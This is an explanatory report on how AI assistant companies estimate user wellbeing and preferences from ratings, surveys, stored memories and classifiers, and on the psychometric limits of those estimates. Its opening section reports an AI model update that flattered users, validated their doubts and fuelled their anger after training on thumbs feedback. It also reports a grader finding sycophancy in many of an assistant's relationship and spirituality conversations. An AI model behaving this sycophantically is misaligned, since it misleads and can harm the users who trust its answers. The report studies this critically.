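# What structured self-report misses when AI systems infer user wellbeing and preferences

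## What assistants infer about their users, and from which signals

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude talk with hundreds of millions of people. The companies that run them want to know whether users are satisfied, what they like, and whether any are in distress. Nobody can observe these things directly, so the companies estimate them from clicks, survey answers, notes kept from earlier chats, and the conversations themselves. Psychologists have long had the same problem with moods, attitudes and depression, and their work on it, called psychometrics, supplies most of the concepts for judging whether such estimates can be trusted.

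Some of the evidence is structured self-report, which is an answer a person gives about themselves in a fixed format, such as a thumbs rating, a 0 to 10 scale or a questionnaire. Some is spontaneous self-report, which is what a person says in conversation about their own feelings, life or wishes, without a fixed question or scale. One short exchange can include both. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant to help her word a request to swap a night shift. She clicks thumbs up under the draft and picks 7 on a card that reads "How are you feeling today, from 0 to 10?" She then adds that she hopes there are no typos, because she has barely slept this week.

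A system may conclude that the draft was good or that she likes her emails short. It may also conclude that she is doing fairly well, that she is exhausted, or even that someone should check on her. The 7 and the remark about sleep already support different conclusions.

### The signals in use

A thumbs rating can change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model writes answers and developers adjust it towards the ones that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the shift,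 and that the thumbs data had probably amplified it because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Thumbs ratings also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI tests candidate models with a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and by those measures people liked the update.

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude shares the conversation with Anthropic as well as the rating, according to a footnote in the company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic's researchers have used such conversations to test newer models.

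Session surveys are narrower. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the rating as a "simple product satisfaction metric" and rules out training on it. The rating doesn't include the transcript, which users can choose whether to share in a separate step. Because the question is about Claude, a programmer who feels miserable but has working code has good reason to answer favourably. Employers can also ask staff their own questions. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* presents short in-product surveys as a complement to usage figures, for learning what people do with Claude and what gets in their way.

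Questionnaires about the user's own life appear mostly in research. The largest example in this report is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In their 28-day randomised trial, 981 people reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The team also ran a separate pop-up survey in ChatGPT, which received 4,076 responses. Its 11 multiple-choice questions were mostly about whether users saw ChatGPT as a tool or something closer to a friend. In a newer variant, Anthropic uses a model-based system called Anthropic Interviewer to run survey interviews, and uses the answers for research and to improve its models and services.

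Assistants store memories about users to personalise their responses. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Sixty-five of them had stored memories, totalling 2,050 entries. The researchers found no request to remember anything for 96% of the entries; ChatGPT had saved these unprompted. About half of all entries (52%) held psychological information, most often a desire or goal, sometimes a feeling, as in the entry that a user "has been feeling lonely at times". Most entries stayed close to what the user had written, but some included an inference. When one participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the request could also have been for a friend's playlist.

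Those entries came from an older version of the feature. In 2026 OpenAI moved to a background process that reads many chats and writes a running profile. OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists the kinds of preference the profile should help ChatGPT follow: instructions, stated tastes and constraints such as being vegetarian, and "implicit preferences" (someone who lives near San Francisco should get local options). Users can read a summary and correct it, but OpenAI says in its help pages that the summary may not include every detail that memory can draw on. A wrong guess could therefore persist because the user doesn't see it and can't correct it.

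Usage logs record behaviour. Claude Code sends Anthropic operational data that include usage patterns but no code. Phang and colleagues used message counts to identify "power users", people who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day of the study. Very high use was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence. The researchers could not have learned this from message counts alone, because two hundred messages in a day might come from a lonely person or from someone translating a manual.

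Transcript classifiers are models that read a conversation and label or score the user's state or the exchange. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 of them, each of which instructs a language model to read a piece of conversation and answer a question with yes, no or unsure. Five check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The other 20 check for narrower cues, such as a user seeking support or an assistant using a pet name, and run only where a related broad classifier has returned a yes. The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, purely for research. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) took a similar approach with a single score. A model labelled the user's messages from "very negative" to "very positive", and the researchers converted the labels to a scale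 from −1 to +1 and compared each user's first three messages with the last three.

Other classifiers trigger a response while the person is still using the assistant. Anthropic runs a small model over active conversations on Claude.ai to detect talk of suicide or self-harm, including in fictional scenarios. When it detects such talk, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. For adults who have named a trusted contact, OpenAI has trained staff review the situation after an automated detection. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short notification. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warns that these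 figures could change materially as the company's methods improve.

Classifier labels can also feed back into training. For the personal guidance study, Anthropic ran an automatic grader over roughly 38,000 conversations to find where Claude had been sycophantic (too ready to agree or praise). The rate was highest in conversations about spirituality (38%), but conversations about relationships, at 25%, produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Anthropic therefore used the patterns it found in relationship conversations to write training scenarios for two newer models. The grader scored Claude's conduct and could not show whether users were better or worse off, although their wellbeing was the stated reason for the work.

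The harm from an error depends on how the inference is used. A mistaken entry about Nirvana leads to a few poor recommendations. A mistaken flag for suicide risk can lead to a worrying message to a relative, and failing to flag a real risk can do far more harm. Errors in a training signal spread furthest, since a small bias in what people reward affects every later user of the model.

### Momentary state, wellbeing and preference

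The companies estimate users' momentary state, wellbeing and preferences. Momentary state is how a person feels or functions now, over minutes or hours. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them, over weeks or longer. A preference is a person's ranking of options, whether they state it, show it in their choices or hold it after reflection.

The nurse's thumbs up indicates only that she liked this draft, or liked it well enough, which is a small preference. Her 7 indicates her momentary state and is a poor basis for judging her life, since the question was about today. Her remark about sleep covers a week, which is longer than most moods last but still a short period for judging how her life is going. None of the three shows whether she would be better off with a different job or with less of the assistant's help. What people prefer can differ from what is good for them, and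 the April 2025 update is at least a warning of that.

Published studies do not always keep these targets separate. Phang and colleagues say they narrowed "emotional well-being" to four outcomes: loneliness, contact with others, dependence and problematic use. The first two describe a person's life and the last two describe the person's relation to a chatbot, but none is the person's own judgement of how life is going. Memory systems can also treat a passing emotion as a lasting one. Dash and colleagues separate lasting desires and intentions from emotions, which they treat as snapshots, but once an assistant has stored "feeling lonely at times", that snapshot can affect its replies for months.

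Even wellbeing alone has no agreed definition. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire accounts hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or what they would want after suitable reflection. Objective-list accounts name goods such as friendship, knowledge or achievement that make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

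Survey measures correspond loosely to these accounts. Affect scales, on which people rate how strongly they feel "nervous" or "enthusiastic", fit hedonism best. Life-satisfaction scales ask people for an overall judgement by their own standards, so they come closest to the desire accounts. The simplest is a single question answered from 0 to 10, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, each rated from 1 to 7, giving a total from 5 to 35. Eudaimonic scales, named after the Greek word for flourishing, cover the kinds of things found on objective lists. Carol Ryff's scales of psychological wellbeing have six dimensions: autonomy, mastery of one's environment, personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. In the 18-item version, each dimension is scored from 3 to 21. These scales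 still rely on self-report, so a person with little autonomy may rate it highly. After a week of night shifts, the nurse could easily score low on affect, middling on life satisfaction and high on purpose, and all three scores could be accurate.

The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire widely used in clinics, covers nine symptoms over the past two weeks, including low mood, loss of interest, tiredness and poor concentration. The person rates each from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3). Totals range from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for further assessment. One item is trouble sleeping or sleeping too much. If the nurse gave it the maximum of 3, she would still need points on at least three other symptoms to reach 10. Her remark is therefore relevant to depression but far from enough to infer it. A low total would show only that she reported few symptoms, not that her life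 was going well.

### From an answer to the thing behind it

Depression, life satisfaction and loneliness are constructs, which are things a measure is meant to capture but nobody can observe directly. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. If the nurse picks 7 and then picks 4 ten minutes later while feeling the same, the question is unreliable. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the same click can be decent evidence that a user liked a reply and poor evidence that the reply did them good. Reliability does not guarantee validity. Someone who gives every reply a thumbs up out of politeness is consistent, but their ratings are poor evidence of which replies they liked.

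To test an interpretation, researchers need a criterion, an outside standard to check the measure against. For a depression questionnaire, that might be a clinician's diagnostic interview. For life satisfaction, the standard is much less obvious.

Psychometricians often write the relation between an answer and a construct as

x = τ + λη + ε

where x is the answer, η (eta) the person's true level of the construct, τ (tau) the starting point, λ (lambda) the sensitivity of the answer to the true level, and ε (epsilon) noise that averages out to zero. In words: answer = starting point + sensitivity × true level + noise. A real 0 to 10 scale has ends and whole-number steps, so the straight line is an approximation.

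The 7 on the nurse's card fits three different explanations. Suppose a user's true level is measured in standard deviations from the average, average users tend to answer 6.5 (τ = 6.5), and each standard deviation of feeling better adds 1.5 points (λ = 1.5). If the nurse is one standard deviation below average, her expected answer is 6.5 − 1.5 = 5. Her 7 could then include 2 points of noise because the assistant had just solved her problem, or it could contain no noise if she starts from 8.5 because she says "fine, thanks" by habit. Her true level could also be slightly above average, since a third of a standard deviation gives exactly 7.

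Asking repeatedly reduces only the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and is independent each time, averaging the nurse's answers from nine occasions reduces it to 0.5, provided her state stays the same. If her starting point is 2 points above everyone else's, averaging leaves that difference unchanged. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. In this model, if true levels have a standard deviation of one and τ and λ are the same for everyone, reliability is 1.5² / (1.5² + 1.5²), or one half.

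A company cannot work out an item's starting point (τ) and sensitivity (λ) from that item alone. Questionnaires have several items partly because the correlations among three or more of them let researchers estimate how strongly each one follows the shared construct. Even with several items, it is an assumption that τ and λ are the same for different groups, or for the same person in January and in June.

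### Conversation is also self-report

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active assessment, in which a model questions a person, from passive assessment, in which it infers their state from text they wrote for other reasons. Passive assessment removes the fixed question and the scale, but it still relies on what people report about themselves. When the nurse writes "I've barely slept this week", she is giving her own account of her sleep, and that account has a starting point (some people mention every bad night and others never do), a sensitivity and plenty of noise. She might not have mentioned her sleep at all if she hadn't been worried about typos.

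A classifier then adds a second layer of measurement. Let x now stand for how exhausted her words sound, and let the classifier's score be y = a + bx + u, with a starting point, sensitivity and noise of its own. Putting the first equation into the second gives

y = (a + bτ) + bλη + (bε + u).

Her habits of expression, τ, and her noise, ε, are still there, and the classifier adds its own noise, u. A better classifier reduces u but not ε, which was in the words before any model read them. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists as separate limitations that self-reports might miss people's true feelings and that classifiers may miss nuances. Both apply when a classifier reads what users say about themselves. Anthropic similarly notes that its sentiment scores capture "only expressed language" in single conversations. People tend to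 describe a problem in their first messages and discuss it in more neutral words later, so the score can rise while the person feels no better.

Text contains more than what people deliberately report. Word choice, the hour of writing and typos might reveal things the nurse never meant to mention, and usage logs involve no report at all. But to establish what such traces mean, researchers tend to go back to questionnaires. Phang and colleagues validated their classifiers on a small set of example conversations and cited correlations with users' survey answers as further support. In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026) had 12 language models estimate the Ryff scores of 111 people in Scotland from transcripts of short recordings in which they described their days under COVID-19 lockdown. They judged the estimates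 against each speaker's own answers to the Ryff questionnaire, which the models matched only modestly. If a speaker had answered too cheerfully, an estimate closer to the truth would have counted as an error.

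## What a short rating can and cannot establish

The nurse took perhaps two seconds to pick 7 on the card. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* divides answering such a question into four steps: a person interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgement and translates it into one of the available responses. A different kind of error can enter at each step.

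### How people arrive at a number

"How are you feeling today?" could refer to mood, health or tiredness. If the nurse rates her health when the company meant to ask about something else, her 7 can be accurate without measuring what the company wanted to know. Repeating a question can also change how people read it. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes an experiment in which people rated how extraverted they were in particular situations. The ratings differed more between situations when each person rated several than when each person rated just one. People who rated several may have inferred that the researchers wanted to hear about differences, and users who see the same check-in every day could infer the same thing.

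Memory matters little for a question about today and more for longer periods. People can report a current feeling by paying attention to it, and a recent one by remembering what happened. For earlier feelings, they rely increasingly on general beliefs about how they usually feel. The PHQ-9 covers two weeks, so the nurse might remember last night's sleep clearly but have to guess about several other nights.

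She then has to weigh what comes to mind. Her exhaustion, her relief that the email is written and Sunday's row with her sister could all count, and she may give too much weight to whatever is foremost in her mind. Psychologists have argued about this error for forty years.

Finally, she has to turn the judgement into a number. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, calls a person's rule for doing this their reporting function. The numbers can be treated as amounts of feeling only if this function is linear (each extra point stands for the same increase in feeling) and is the same across people and over time. The answer labels also affect which number she chooses. In 2008, two surveys asked representative samples of the Dutch population how satisfied they were with their lives. One offered four answers, with "very satisfied" at the top. The other offered five, with "extraordinarily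 satisfied" above "very satisfied". *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* (DeJonge, Veenhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that stretching both scales to a common range gave an average of 5.9 for one survey and 8.2 for the other. A company that rewords its check-in could see a jump of that size without any change in its users.

### How much noise is in one answer

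Researchers can estimate a questionnaire's reliability from how well its items agree with each other. With a single question, they have to compare a person's answers on different occasions and work out how much of the difference reflects real change rather than measurement error.

Panel studies, which question the same people every year, make this possible. Lucas and the psychologist M. Brent Donnellan split the variation in life satisfaction into a part that stays fixed for each person, a part that drifts slowly, and a part that lasts only one year. Counting the last part entirely as noise gave a reliability of about 0.67 in two long-running panels. That figure is probably too low, because people do have bad years. In *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (2012), they analysed four national panels with more than 68,000 people and added answers about satisfaction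 with particular areas of life. If someone's life satisfaction and their satisfaction with those areas dip in the same year, the dip is less likely to be noise. Including these answers raised the reliability estimates by an average of 16%, to roughly 0.75.

A more direct test gave a lower figure. Lucas and two colleagues asked people about their life satisfaction at the start and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. Few people's lives change much in an hour, the questions in between had no major effect, and the early and late answers correlated equally well with the same people's answers from previous years (0.40 to 0.50). Most of the disagreement therefore looks like noise.

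Reliability can be converted into points on the scale. If answers have a standard deviation s and reliability r, the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of

standard error = s × √(1 − r).

With s = 2 and r = 0.7, the standard error of measurement is 2 × √0.3, or about 1.1 points. A user who answers 7 could easily have a true level from about 5 to 9. Two answers from the same user both contain this error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 1.1, or about 1.55 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, a user's rating therefore has to change by about 1.96 × 1.55, or roughly 3 points, before the change exceeds what noise alone would commonly produce.

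*Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan* gives a standard deviation of 2.34 for a life-satisfaction question answered from 0 to 10, so assuming 2 isn't especially pessimistic. Using 2.34 would raise the threshold to about 3.6 points. These reliabilities come from questions about life as a whole. A company that asks about today would need its own reliability estimate, and would have to collect the repeat answers quickly because moods change.

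Asking more questions helps. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of k equally good items that measure the same thing with independent noise:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one item has a reliability of 0.7, two items together have a reliability of 0.82 and five have 0.92. Averaging five answers cuts the noise from 1.1 points to about 0.5, so a user's score would have to change by only 1.4 points, instead of 3, to be distinguishable from noise. In practice the gain is somewhat smaller, because a person who is distracted or irritable during one question is probably still so during the next.

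Researchers disagree about whether the extra questions are worth asking. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* recommends keeping all five items of the Satisfaction With Life Scale because the total was more stable over time than any single item. But Cheung and Lucas found in large representative samples that single questions and longer scales had very similar correlations with other variables. These findings are compatible because noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.33 with one item and 0.38 with five. That difference is acceptable in a study of ten thousand respondents, but the difference between a 3-point and a 1.4-point threshold matters much more for a single user.

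### Mood and the question before

In 1983 Schwarz and Clore published two experiments suggesting that people judge their whole lives by their mood when asked. In one, participants wrote about pleasant or unpleasant events in their lives. In the other, researchers contacted people on days with good or bad weather. People in better moods reported much higher life satisfaction. The effect disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the likely cause of the mood, perhaps because people stopped relying on their mood once they had another explanation for it.

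Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked people how satisfied they were with their dating and with their lives, and varied the order of the two questions. The answers were much more strongly correlated when the dating question came first, presumably because it brought dating to mind and people then gave dating more weight in judging their lives.

Both results became standard reasons for distrusting happiness surveys, but the evidence behind them was thin. Lucas reports that the mood studies averaged just 11 participants per condition. Their effects were also too large to be plausible. If a one-standard-deviation improvement in mood raises reported life satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations, an exercise that improves mood by that much should raise life satisfaction by only 0.4. The published effects on life satisfaction typically ranged from 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large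 as the usual effect of such exercises on mood itself.

Yap and colleagues later ran nine replications of the mood experiments with five to ten times as many participants as the originals, and the combined effect was about 0.15 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.3 points, well below the noise in a single answer. Lucas and Lawless found no effect of weather in answers from almost a million Americans. Schimmack and Oishi failed to reproduce the large differences from question order, and their meta-analysis of earlier work found mostly small ones. They argued that people already consider important matters such as health and romance when they judge their lives, so a reminder adds little, while trivial matters do not seem relevant even after a reminder.

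One large exception comes from survey data collected by the polling company Gallup. The economist Angus Deaton found that asking people about politics just before life satisfaction moderately lowered their life satisfaction ratings. A buffer question that turned people's attention back to their own lives removed the effect.

So a good mood or an awkward preceding question is unlikely to ruin one person's life-satisfaction answer. But the nurse's card asks about today, so her answer ought to follow her mood.

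### Habits of answering

Some people have answering habits that don't depend on what the question is about. One is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, which raises the starting point in the previous section's equation (answer = starting point + sensitivity × true level + noise). All five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale are positive, so someone who agrees one point too strongly with each scores 5 points too high. A designer can counter this by wording some statements negatively. This isn't possible with a single question, although a 0 to 10 rating has no statement to agree with.

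Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale. It makes a user's ratings more sensitive to changes in wellbeing, so the same modest improvement can take one user from 6 to 7 and an extreme responder from 6 to 10. A dashboard that flags large drops will flag the extreme responder more often, even if both users have equally good and bad weeks.

Averaging many ratings can make people's answering habits more prominent. Watson and Tellegen raised this concern about studies that repeatedly ask people how they feel. Suppose the variance in a single rating is 1 from real differences between people, 0.3 from answering habits and 2 from noise. Habits then make up 9% of the total. Averaging twenty ratings reduces the noise variance to 0.1 but leaves the other two unchanged, so the share from habits rises to 21%. A company would see very stable averages for each user and might take that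 stability as proof that it was measuring wellbeing.

Careless answers are harder to spot in a short survey than in a long one. Researchers often exclude people who give the same response to every item, but this check needs several items and can still mislead. Nine answers of "not at all" on the PHQ-9 may come from a healthy person or from someone rushing to finish. Random clicking, by contrast, tends to produce a positive screen. Each PHQ-9 item scores from 0 to 3, so someone who clicks at random will average 13.5 in total and reach the screening threshold of 10 nearly nine times out of ten. Where depression is uncommon, even a small share of users clicking at random can make up a noticeable share of the apparent cases.

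### The first answer in a series

For decades, researchers who surveyed the same people repeatedly noticed that reports of symptoms and bad moods fell after the first round. The usual explanation was that people got bored and under-reported later. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) tested this in four field experiments. They randomly varied the day people started, so that they could compare newcomers with people who had been answering for a while on the same day.

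The first experiment followed law graduates taking the American bar examination, along with their partners. One group started a week after the exam, when most were on holiday and the people already keeping diaries had calmed down. In their first morning reports, the newcomers rated their anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than the diary group did. These initial answers appeared to be too high, since boredom among the diary keepers would not easily explain why newcomers reported so much anxiety on holiday. Across the experiments, this elevation was larger for negative states and physical symptoms than for positive states, and it shrank to between 0.15 and 0.29 standard deviations when students answered every two months instead of daily.

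Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, repeated the design online with 5,285 people in three studies. First-time respondents rated their current anxiety 0.33 standard deviations higher than people who had answered the day before. On the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, first-timers averaged 9.17 and second-timers 8.47. In one study, taking part in an earlier survey did not by itself make people noticeably calmer. Two groups saw the anxiety scale for the first time on the same day, and their scores were practically the same even though one group had already completed a survey with other questions.

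Why first answers run high is still unclear. Shrout and colleagues tested the idea that people treat a new survey as a new conversation, in which they should mention everything relevant, and found no support for it. They think a more promising explanation is that people give less extreme answers as they become familiar with a scale.

Other work has found little or no such bias. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* reports little evidence of a consistent effect across seven studies that prompted people for their feelings during daily life. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* reports no elevation with either answer format. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* does report differences between the first day of a diary and a week later. Anvari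 and colleagues point out that the seven-study analysis compared people with their own later answers, so real changes over time could have hidden the effect. The experiments with random starting days avoid that problem and deserve more weight, but the size of the bias clearly depends on the setting.

An AI company could easily make the mistake of surveying new users in their first week, surveying them again a month later, and crediting the assistant with the improvement. Random assignment protects against this as long as all groups answer the same questions on the same schedule. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, for example, elevated first answers would affect each group about equally, so comparisons between the groups would still hold. A fall in loneliness within one group would be weaker evidence that the assistant helped, because elevated first answers could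 explain some of it.

### The PHQ-9 against a clinical interview

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) combined individual participant data from 100 studies that gave people both the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview. Of the 44,503 participants, about 10% had major depression according to the interview. The main analysis used the studies with semistructured interviews, in which a trained clinician covers set topics but also applies clinical judgement. In those studies, 85% of people with major depression scored at or above the usual threshold of 10 (sensitivity), and 85% of people without it scored below 10 (specificity).

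Those figures are good for nine questions that take a couple of minutes, but the share of people scoring 10 or more who are depressed can be well below 85%. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, 85 of those 100 would score 10 or more, and so would 135 (15%) of the other 900. Only 85 of the 220 people scoring 10 or more, or 39%, would have the condition. If 5% of the group were depressed instead of 10%, the figure would fall to 23%. A score below 10 is more informative, since only 15 of the 780 people with such scores in the original example would have major depression.

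Counting everyone above the threshold would also give a poor estimate of how common depression is. In this example, the estimate is 22%, more than twice the true rate. Surveying more people would not correct this, because the questionnaire would keep misclassifying people in the same way.

The questionnaire's sensitivity also depends on which kind of interview it is compared with. Against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers can read from a script, sensitivity was a median of 21 percentage points lower across the thresholds the team examined, while specificity hardly changed. Some of the questionnaire's apparent error may therefore be error in the interview used to check it. Every kind of interview also depends on what the person is willing to tell the interviewer.

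The studies excluded people from psychiatric settings and people already identified as having symptoms of depression, because screening is meant to find unrecognised cases. Chatbot users are a different mixture, and people in treatment may be especially likely to talk to an assistant about it. A company that wants to use the PHQ-9 could reasonably start from the 0.85 figures, but it would have to check them on its own users.

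### Ratings and what people do next

A single rating is still informative despite these many sources of error. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used decades of annual surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, with roughly 700,000 observations. They examined whether people's satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health in one year predicted whether they changed jobs, moved, separated or went into hospital by the next.

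Lower ratings were associated with more departures in every country and every area of life. The relationship was close to linear in most cases, and it held when the researchers compared each person's answers over time. Someone who usually answers 8 becomes more likely to leave when their answer drops to 6, so a general tendency to answer negatively cannot explain the result.

Kaiser and Oswald also compared the single rating with a group of economic and social facts, including income, employment status, education, marital status and number of children. The rating predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though most of the margins were small. For job changes in Germany, the model with the rating explained 10.3% of the variation and the model with the economic and social facts explained 9.0%. For housing moves in Australia, the model with the rating explained 19.5% and the model with the facts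 explained 22.0%. Both models also included each person's own baseline, so these percentages don't show what the rating contributed by itself. Still, one question predicted about as well as a long list of facts that would take much more effort to collect.

Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow communicate a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues reject that inference in *Discourse on measurement* (2025). They imagine a survey question about how many Beach Boys records a person has bought. The answers would probably predict arthritis and heart disease because they would track age, but nobody would call them a measure of health.

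The objection succeeds against the claim that ratings form a numerical scale, but it is weaker against ratings in general. Job satisfaction and leaving a job concern the same thing, unlike record collections and arthritis, and the pattern within individuals is hard to explain unless lower numbers usually mean that people feel worse about the job. This supports treating ratings as ordered, but it does not establish that going from 4 to 5 is the same improvement as going from 8 to 9, or that someone at 8 is twice as satisfied as someone at 4. Averaging ratings assumes equal steps, so a small difference between two averages can depend on how people use the scale.

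A rating can predict well across a population without predicting well for one person. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. In the British data, the chance was higher among the least satisfied, but even they were more likely to stay than to change jobs in the following year.

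### Group averages and decisions about one user

Short ratings can be useful for comparing large groups. Suppose a company randomly gives two versions of an assistant to 1,000 users each and asks them all the same 0 to 10 question. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/1,000), or 0.09 points. A difference of about 0.2 would exceed the noise, whereas a single user's rating would have to change by 3 points to do so.

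But the same precision makes small biases look like findings. The mood effect in the replications was 0.3 points on this scale, which is negligible for an individual but clearly visible in a comparison of this size. If one version of the assistant shows its question after a successful task and the other shows it at the start of a session, the difference in ratings may come from the timing. The company needs to keep the wording, timing and preceding screen the same, and check that similar shares of users answer in each group. Even then, the result applies only to what users were asked about.

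Decisions about one person are much harder to support. Suppose a company flags everyone whose rating falls by 3 points or more from one month to the next. Among a million users whose true level had not changed, noise alone would cause roughly 26,000 to be flagged. People flagged for a single very low answer will also tend to give a higher one next time, even if nobody helps them. If the average answer is 6.5 and the correlation between repeated answers is 0.7, people who answer 2 will average about 3.4 the next time (6.5 − 0.7 × 4.5). A company that sent them all a supportive message would see this 1.4-point improvement even if the message had no effect, and could easily credit the message.

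A low rating can still be a good reason to ask another question. If the nurse had picked 2, the assistant could have asked what was wrong, and the question would have done little harm if she had picked 2 by mistake. The assistant would need much better evidence before contacting her relatives, storing "user is depressed" in her profile or changing how it treats her for months. Such evidence could include several answers over time and, for depression, a clinician's assessment.

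## Answers that are missing or withheld

Asking users several times helps only if they answer, and users rate very little of what they read. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Only 2% of their conversations received any rating, even though the sample left out people who had barely tried the tool. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the rate at 0.5% to 5% of interactions for language models in commercial use.

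A low response rate makes an average noisier, which matters little to a company with millions of users. A low rate biases the average only when the people who answer differ from the people who don't, so a company needs to know why answers are missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians, following Donald Rubin, sort missing data by what the gaps depend on. Answers are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to anything about the users. If the nurse's check-in card randomly fails to load for one user in ten, the company loses some answers but its average stays unbiased.

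Answers are called "missing at random", a misleading name, when what the company already knows about its users explains the gaps. Suppose half of 1,000 users work nights. Among day workers, 60% answer the card, with an average of 7, and among night workers, 20% answer, with an average of 5. The raw average of the 400 answers is 6.5. Weighting the two halves equally lowers the average to 6, which is correct as long as the night workers who answered feel much like those who didn't.

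Answers are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the unseen answer itself, even among users who look identical in the company's records. The nurse might skip the card on her worst days because she can't face it. Write R = 1 if a user answers, Y for the answer the user gave or would have given, and X for everything the company knows about the user. Then:

- missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)
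- missing at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)
- missing not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y once X is fixed

*Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025) points out that the observed answers cannot show that the other answers are missing at random. To check, the company would need the missing answers.

### Why more ratings do not help

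Suppose an assistant helps 800 users and harms 200. Ratings come from 5% of the helped users and 2% of the harmed users, and every rating is truthful. The company receives 40 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down, so its dashboard shows 91% positive, although the assistant helped only 80% of users. With a million users in the same proportions, it would receive 40,000 thumbs up and 4,000 thumbs down, and the dashboard would still show 91%, with a tiny margin of error.

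The company can't work backwards from the clicks either. If q is the share of users helped, and r₊ and r₋ are the rates at which helped and harmed users leave ratings, then among N users

thumbs up = N × q × r₊ and thumbs down = N × (1 − q) × r₋.

That gives two counts and three unknowns. The company would get the same 44 clicks if the assistant had helped 500 people, 8% of whom rated it, and harmed 500, 0.8% of whom did. If the company assumes nothing about the 956 silent users, the share helped could be anywhere from 4% to 99.6%. In *Sequential identification of nonignorable missing data mechanisms*, Sadinle and Reiter (2017) state the general result that nobody can estimate such models from the data alone, so the analyst has to add assumptions.

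One honest response is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the estimate under different assumptions. If helped users are k times as likely to leave a rating as harmed users, the estimated share helped is U / (U + kD), where U and D are the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down. For the 44 clicks:

| Rating rate of helped users, relative to harmed users (k) | Estimated share helped |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96% |
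| 1 | 91% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 10 | 50% |

The dashboard's 91% therefore rests on an assumption too, namely that k is 1.

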